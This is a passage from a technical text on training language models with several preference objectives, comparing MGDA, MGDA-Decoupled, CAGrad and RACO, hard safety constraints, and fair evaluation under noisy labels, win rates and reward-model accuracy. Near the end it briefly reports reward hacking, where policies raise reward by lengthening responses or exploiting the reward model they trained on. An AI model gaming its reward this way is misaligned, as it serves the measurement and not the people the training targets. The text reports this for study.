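as short as possible, and steps in the opposite direction. If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small enough step lowers both losses. If it is zero, the model is Pareto critical and MGDA stops. When the gradients point in conflicting directions, the solution is

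λ = (|g₂|² − g₁ · g₂) / |g₁ − g₂|²,

where g₁ · g₂ is the dot product and |g| is a gradient's length.

In the earlier model with utility a · detail + b · caution, the helpfulness gradient at a = b = 0 is (−1, 0.5) and the harmlessness gradient is (0.5, −1). The formula gives λ = 2.25/4.5 = 0.5 and a combined gradient of (−0.25, −0.25). A step of size 0.5 raises a, b and both utility differences to 0.125. The earlier weighted sum, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, made harmlessness worse.

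MGDA also limits the influence of duplicate objectives. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) describes four similar objectives, such as helpfulness and instruction following, that conflict with harmlessness. Equal weighting gives the four 80% of the total weight and harmlessness 20%. If the four have identical gradients, MGDA takes the same step as if there were only one of them.

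But MGDA can stop training altogether. If two objectives use opposite labels for the same pair, some λ always cancels their gradients, so z stays at its initial value.

MGDA also handles the logistic loss badly once one objective is satisfied. The logistic loss shrinks the gradients of satisfied pairs, and MGDA counteracts this by giving them more weight. Suppose training has reached a utility difference of 4 on the harmlessness pair but still 0 on the helpfulness pair. The harmlessness gradient is then only about 4% as long as the helpfulness gradient. MGDA chooses the shortest weighted average of the two, so it gives 97% of the weight to harmlessness, the objective that needs it least.

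GAPO, a method for reinforcement learning, divides each gradient by its length before combining them. Vári-Kakas and colleagues adapt this idea to DPO as a baseline. They object that it treats a nearly solved objective as no less urgent than an unsolved one. Their own method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its loss and finds the non-negative coefficients, adding up to one, that minimise

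|c₁ · g₁/loss₁ + c₂ · g₂/loss₂|.

It then applies these coefficients to the original gradients. For the logistic loss, the ratio of the slope's magnitude to the loss is 0.24 at z = −4, 0.72 at z = 0 and 0.99 at z = 4. Satisfied objectives therefore no longer have the shortest vectors, and contradicted ones get more weight. The table shows the effect of one step of size 0.5 in the example.

| Method | Change in z for helpfulness (now 0) | Change in z for harmlessness (now 4) |
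|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.61 | −0.48 |
| MGDA | +0.0005 | +0.015 |
| Gradients scaled to equal length | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | +0.72 | −0.57 |

MGDA-Decoupled avoids the stall but no longer guarantees that a step lowers every loss. Its coefficients here are 0.59 and 0.41, so it behaves much like equal weights. Giving up a little harmlessness is reasonable when that objective is already well satisfied, though a user might not expect it from a method designed to resolve conflicts.

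Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tried the methods on an artificial problem in which two losses share the same best solution but one is much steeper. MGDA-Decoupled reached the solution in 265 steps, scaled gradients in 319, GroupDRO in 823 and equal weights in 1,201, while plain MGDA stalled.

They then trained Gemma 2 (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) with DPO on four UltraFeedback objectives and used GPT-4o to compare the models' responses with the best response in the dataset. MGDA-Decoupled had the best overall score for both models, and for Gemma it was the only method with a statistically significant improvement over the starting model. But on the individual objectives, it beat equal weights by only 0.3 to 1.4 points in wins minus losses, and the significance tests didn't compare the two. The comparison included no other fixed weights. As Vári-Kakas and colleagues point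 out, the UltraFeedback objectives overlap a lot, so a dataset with stronger conflicts would be a better test.

Plain MGDA did much worse in Lu and colleagues' experiments. PAMA, which applies the MGDA principle to language models, reached 34–38% accuracy on the maths problems, against at least 78% with fixed weights. They had to rebuild PAMA because its code wasn't public, so errors in their version could explain part of the low accuracy.

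### Conflict-averse descent and RACO

Conflict-averse gradient descent, CAGrad, takes the average gradient as its starting point and corrects it in favour of the objective that would otherwise improve least. The version for language models replaces the average with the user's weighted gradient, g. The corrected gradient is

g + c · |g| · G/|G|, where G = p₁ · g₁ + p₂ · g₂.

The number c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. The shares p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and minimise G · g + c · |g| · |G|. This choice of shares gives the largest possible improvement to the objective that gains least from the step.

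With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the detail and caution example, g is (−0.85, 0.35) and harmlessness would get worse. The best shares are 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, so the correction points entirely along the harmlessness gradient. One step of size 0.5 from a = b = 0 gives these utility differences:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.03 | −0.78 |
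| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| MGDA | 0.13 | 0.13 |

CAGrad thus moves from the weighted sum towards MGDA as c grows, and at c = 0.8 both objectives improve.

Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad overcorrects in language models. Gradients over billions of parameters are noisy, and with unequal weights, the weighted gradient helps the less important objective least in every batch, so that objective gets a large share of the correction. Their method RACO, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for it.

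Their own example has two prompts on which two objectives always disagree, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives 69% of the first correction to the objective with the weight of 0.05, and the correction points partly against the weighted gradient. Clipping cuts that share from 0.69 to 0.05 and leaves the other at 0.31, so the correction points almost exactly along the weighted gradient. The losses develop as follows:

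| | Loss with weight 0.05 | Loss with weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO's clipping, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Unsurprisingly, the plain weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps and full gradients instead of random batches, RACO converges only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. An ordinary weighted sum could converge to the same points. Clipping can therefore help by leading to a different one of these points, or by leaving the minor objective better optimized when training stops early, but it can't reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums miss. They also prove that clipping speeds up progress on the weighted loss, but only relative to unclipped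 CAGrad.

RACO and the MGDA methods compute a separate gradient for each objective at every step. Combining the gradients adds little computation. An exact formula exists for two objectives, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the overhead negligible with four.

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test against a tuned weighted sum, comparing RACO with weighted DPO losses and with AMoPO, which also uses no reward model, at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8. They used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, and the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of them. RACO achieved the best trade-offs between quality and conciseness for both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality of Llama's summaries, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Clipping helped most at the extreme weights.

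On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 judged the responses of four small models, putting harmlessness before helpfulness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53–77% of comparisons with the two other methods. With equal weights it won 47–71%. With a weight of 0.2 its win rate fell as low as 43%, and it lost some of the matchups. All the percentages are multiples of 1/166, so each probably comes from 166 judgments, and anything between about 42% and 58% could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tuned c, which the weighted sum doesn't have, for each kind of model, with values from 0.4 to 0.8.

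### Who chooses the trade-off

MGDA and MGDA-Decoupled accept no weights, so the algorithm determines the compromise between objectives. For Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled did best on one objective and scaled gradients did best on the other three. Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs are inherent to the algorithms. They see a fairness argument for geometric methods, because fixed weights tend to favour objectives that are easy to learn or common in the data. That is a good reason to distrust weights that nobody chose deliberately, but a developer who has decided that safety should count four times as much as style cannot set that ratio in MGDA.

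RACO starts from the stated weights and caps the correction. It follows those weights only approximately. In the example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the minor objective is still better off after 100 steps than under the weighted sum. In practice, c is a second control over the trade-off, and setting it to zero restores the weighted sum exactly. A useful comparison for RACO would therefore include weighted sums that give the minor objective somewhat more weight.

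### Separate models and hard constraints

Separate models make sense when users want different compromises, or when the weights may change after training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes training one model per objective and combining them later, which avoids a new training run for every compromise. Rewarded Soup averages the models' parameters using the user's weights, while MOD averages their next-word probabilities, which requires running all the models at once. Bone Soups trains each model on an uneven mixture of objectives instead of a single one, and accounts for those mixtures when combining the models. Averaging parameters is risky if most pairs conflict.

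In RLHF, one can separate only the reward models. Zeng and colleagues cite Llama 2, whose developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. This keeps the two sets of labels from interfering with each other during reward-model training, and the developers can change the weight on each reward without retraining either model.

A hard constraint is better when one objective must meet a minimum regardless of how well the model does on the other. In a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can always make up for more harm. Constrained methods instead maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A common method subtracts λ times the harm score from the helpfulness score and raises λ whenever the average harm score exceeds the limit. This sets the weight automatically, but the average can stay below the limit even when a few responses are very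 harmful.

In Liu and Yan's GSM8K experiment, the comparisons favour detailed explanations, but the chosen response has the wrong answer in 71% of pairs. The model initially gave wrong answers a probability of 36%. Two constrained methods, SafeDPO and PD-DPO, reduced this to about 1% or less, while CoDPO raised it by 8 percentage points. Liu and Yan consider CoDPO's trade-off better because it learned more of the preference for detail, but a constrained method is the right choice for a maths tutor.

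## Comparing losses fairly when the test labels are noisy too

A developer who has trained the same model with several losses can't pick the best result by comparing the loss values. Suppose model P gives all ten test comparisons a utility difference z of 0.1, while model Q gives nine of them a z of 4 and ranks the tenth wrongly, with a z of −1.

| Average loss | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
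| Indicator | 0 | 0.1 |
| Logistic | 0.644 | 0.148 |
| Squared | 0.81 | 8.5 |

Q's logistic loss of 0.148 and P's squared loss of 0.81 are in different units, so comparing them is meaningless. Scoring both models with the same loss doesn't show which is better either, because Q does better on the logistic loss and P does better on the other two. It is fairer to compare how often each model gets the order right, whether its predicted choice probabilities match real choices, and how well a language model behaves after training on its utilities.

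### Accuracy against flipped labels

Suppose a model orders a share a of the test pairs correctly, and each test label is flipped with probability ε. The model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a · (1 − ε) + (1 − a) · ε.

| Flip rate of the test labels | Truly 85% accurate | Truly 90% accurate | Perfect model | Lowest logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
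| 0% | 85% | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 78% | 82% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 71% | 74% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 64% | 66% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 40% | 57% | 58% | 60% | 0.67 |

Uniform flips shrink the gap in measured accuracy between two models without reversing it, as with the indicator loss. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) therefore argues that a held-out set with noisy labels is a reliable basis for choosing between classifiers. You can choose without knowing ε, but you need it to calculate the true accuracy, which is (measured accuracy − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If measured accuracy is 74%, true accuracy is 80% when ε is 0.1, 90% when it is 0.2 and 98% when it is 0.25.

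Smaller gaps take more labels to detect. Suppose the 90% model is right and the 85% model wrong on 10% of pairs, and the reverse holds on 5%. The gap then reaches two standard errors with about 240 clean labels, or about 660 labels with a 20% flip rate. These counts assume a paired analysis, which accounts for both models being tested on the same pairs. Treating the two accuracies as independent raises the 660 to about 1,770. Collecting three votes per pair and testing against the majority lowers the flip rate to 10.4%, but this takes about 380 pairs, or 1,140 votes. If new pairs are easy to get, annotators' time is better spent labeling more pairs once each.

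Noisy test labels can rank two models in the wrong order when some examples are more likely to be mislabeled than others. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) gives an example with image classifiers, where 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors were unevenly spread across images. The classifier that scored higher on the noisy labels, 46.5% to 45.9%, scored lower on the correct labels, 65.8% to 69.9%. Similarly, in preference data, a model that has learned the annotators' bias toward long answers will do well on those annotators' labels.

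If measured accuracy is clearly above 1 − ε, either the estimate of ε is too high or the model can predict the labelling errors, because random flips would not allow such a score. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text classification benchmark with real labelling errors, checks whether a model has learned the errors by counting how often it reproduces the wrong labels on unseen examples. With two options and random flips, a 90% accurate model should agree with about 10% of the flipped test labels. A much higher share means the model has learned a pattern in the mistakes.

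### The floor under the logistic loss

The last column of the table assumes that the clean answer is certain for every pair. With ε = 0.2, the best possible prediction is then 80% for the better option, which gives an average loss of

−0.8 · log 0.8 − 0.2 · log 0.2 = 0.50.

If the flips are random, no model can keep its loss below 0.50 on a large held-out set, so a training loss below 0.50 indicates that the model has memorised individual label errors. Close calls raise this lower limit further, to 0.65 if the true utility difference is 1 for every pair.

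A model can have a high held-out loss even if it orders the options correctly. At this flip rate, a model that puts every pair in the right order with a utility difference of 6 has a held-out loss of 1.20, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving all options the same utility. Dividing all its utilities by 4.3 brings the loss down to 0.50 without changing the order. Before comparing logistic losses, one should therefore rescale each model's utilities by a single number fitted on separate held-out labels. Otherwise the comparison penalises models trained with losses that don't fix the scale of the utilities, such as the bounded sigmoid loss.

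### Calibration of the predicted choices

A model is calibrated if people choose A in 70% of the comparisons for which it predicts a 70% chance of A. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends this definition from pairs to whole rankings and reports that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with their accuracy on a benchmark. Calibration can't replace accuracy, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the options come in random order.

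When test labels may be flipped, a fair comparison depends on which probability each loss trains the model to predict. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, and a 20% flip rate lowers A's recorded share to 74%. A model trained with the logistic loss should predict 74%, while one trained with rDPO's correction should predict 90%. Both predictions are right for their own targets, but testing against the raw labels would make the second look overconfident. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) solves this by grouping predictions of similar confidence and correcting each group's measured accuracy for the flip rate. This requires only the average flip rate in each group, which is much easier to estimate than whether a particular label is wrong.

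### Predicting the next choice or recovering the truth

A model can predict noisy choices almost as well as possible and still have the wrong utilities. If A's utility is 0.01 higher than B's, people who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose A 50.25% of the time. A model that ranks A first therefore agrees with 50.25% of the labels, and one that ranks B first agrees with 49.75%. It takes 160,000 labels to separate the two models' accuracies by two standard errors.

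In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study when the true utility can be recovered. They model it as a weighted sum of features, with non-negative weights that add up to one. They measure the share of pairs that a learned utility orders differently from the true one, and separately the distance between the learned and true weights.

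They first consider passive data, where the learner doesn't choose which pairs people compare. Without noise, the number of labels needed to learn the order to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of features. With Bradley-Terry noise, no method is efficient for every possible source of pairs, because the source might supply only near ties like the one above. Efficient learning is possible if the pairs are spread out enough that near ties are rare.

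Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose the features are correctness and clarity, and in every pair one answer is better on both. Any non-negative weights then predict every label, so a model that uses only clarity scores 100% on held-out pairs from the same source. Its mistake shows up only on pairs where one answer is clearer and the other is more correct. Bradley-Terry noise helps because it reveals the sizes of utility differences, which makes the weights recoverable if the pairs vary enough in every direction.

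Choosing the queries removes the dependence on luck. A researcher could ask whether one more unit of correctness is worth more than one more unit of clarity, then adjust the trade-off based on the answer. Each error-free answer roughly halves the range of possible weights, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and follow the majority. If the vote is close to even, they stop, because the true weight must be near the trade-off they just tested.

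The method doesn't transfer directly to language models because it is hard to write two answers that differ by exact amounts in chosen features. But a test set can still include pairs in which each answer is better in a different way, and these can distinguish models that ordinary held-out pairs can't.

### A flip-injection test

Adding known errors to the training data shows how each loss copes with them:

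1. Set aside test pairs with labels you trust.
2. Reverse 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels in the training and validation data, using the same reversals for every loss.
3. At each flip rate, give every loss the same number of tuning trials, and select its settings by accuracy on the flipped validation labels.
4. Retrain with the selected settings for several random seeds, changing both the reversed labels and the model's starting point.
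5. Plot accuracy on the trusted test labels against the flip rate, with the spread between seeds.

Research on noisy labels usually measures accuracy on clean test labels, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The validation labels should stay noisy, however, because clean ones won't be available for tuning in practice. For the same reason, the assumed flip rate in a flip-corrected loss should be tuned rather than set to the true rate.

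The settings to tune include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and, for DPO, β, whose best value differs between losses. Tuning one loss more than another can make it look better when it isn't. If all settings are equally good and validation accuracy has a standard error of one point, the best of 20 settings will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, and the best of five about 1.2 points better. A separate test set removes this bias, but not the real advantage of a more thorough search.

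The number of seeds limits how small a difference the test can detect. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 1.3 points. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors would take 32 runs of each loss. Using the same reversals and starting points for every loss may reduce the number of runs needed.

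Errors already in the data add to the injected ones. With an original flip rate ε₀ and an injected rate ε₁, the combined rate is

ε₀ + ε₁ − 2 · ε₀ · ε₁.

If 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate to 32%, and flipping 40% raises it to 44%. Many published flip experiments start with labels that are already noisy, so their results at zero added flips don't show how the losses perform on clean data.

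Uniform flips are also the errors that symmetric losses and rDPO are designed for, so a second test should reverse labels the way the real annotators seem to err, for instance on close pairs or in favour of long answers. The flip rate matters too, since a loss that wins only when 40% of labels are flipped is of little use for data with 5% errors.

### Win rate as the final measure

A common final measure of a language model is its win rate, the probability that people prefer its response to an opponent's for the same prompt. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a measure grounded in preference data alone should respect people's preferences and weight responses by how often the model writes them. It proves that only the win rate against some opponent, or a transformed version of it, does both. Accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second requirement because the model may almost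 never write the responses in it. Average reward is equivalent to a transformed win rate only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

Win rates also have problems, one of which is that the ranking of models can depend on the opponent they are compared with. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models judge the responses of 20 others. In four selected trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4–8% of prompts, for example because they formed a cycle, compared with 21–23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed no such cycles, but the ranking still depended on the opponent.

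Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry utilities to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Six losses would need 15 match-ups instead of six against a fixed opponent, which is manageable. The judge should also see each pair of responses in both orders, since judges often favour the response in a particular position.

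Judging errors shrink win rates in the same way as accuracies. If the judge reverses 20% of verdicts at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports standard errors of up to 1.9 points on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, so two models a few points apart may be equally good. It also warns that the software's reported error for the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, leaves out sampling error. That reported error is at most 0.26 points and describes only the fit of the adjustment.

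Halpern and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that identical win rates can correspond to different average utilities. Gölz and colleagues note that their results on lost utility also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which pool different people's votes under one Bradley-Terry model. If a few users have much more at stake than the rest, a win rate should be reported with a separate measure of serious harm.

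### Whether reward-model accuracy predicts behaviour

Training a language model with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers would like to rely on accuracy. Whether accuracy is a reliable guide depends on how they use the rewards. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by having them pick the one correct response out of four. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

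The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. The language model started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached. Some of the most accurate reward models barely helped, because they and the language model were built on different base models.

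In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between accuracy and improvement in true reward. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Accuracy ignores the sizes of utility differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the language model is likely to write. For example, a reward model might score nonsense far below everything else but give all sensible answers nearly the same reward. Even if it ranks every answer correctly, the language model can improve more slowly than it would with a less accurate reward model that gives sensible answers more widely separated rewards. Two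 losses can therefore produce reward models that are equally accurate but differ in how useful they are for training.

Some ordering errors also do no harm. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely mainly when its reward is above the language model's current average. If a reward model wrongly scores one bad response above another, but both scores are below the average, the error hardly matters. Undervaluing a mediocre response can even help, because the language model might otherwise settle on it and never find a better one. Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to ignore errors in which the rejected responses score below the average. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the outcome better, though still not well.

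A reward model's accuracy can also change during training. In a small simulation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model was accurate for the initial outputs but became less so as the outputs changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its benchmark score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise rewards by making responses longer, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

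Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding poor candidates, but the final choice between losses requires training a language model with each remaining reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) controlled such a test by using the same prompts, starting model and settings in every run, so that only the reward model differed. Its evaluators were also independent of the reward models, which matters because a language model may have learned to exploit the reward model it trained on.

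That set-up turns the reward model's outputs into ranks and rewards the language model according to rank. This would be wrong for comparing losses, because it keeps the order of the responses but discards the sizes of the utility differences, which often distinguish one loss from another.
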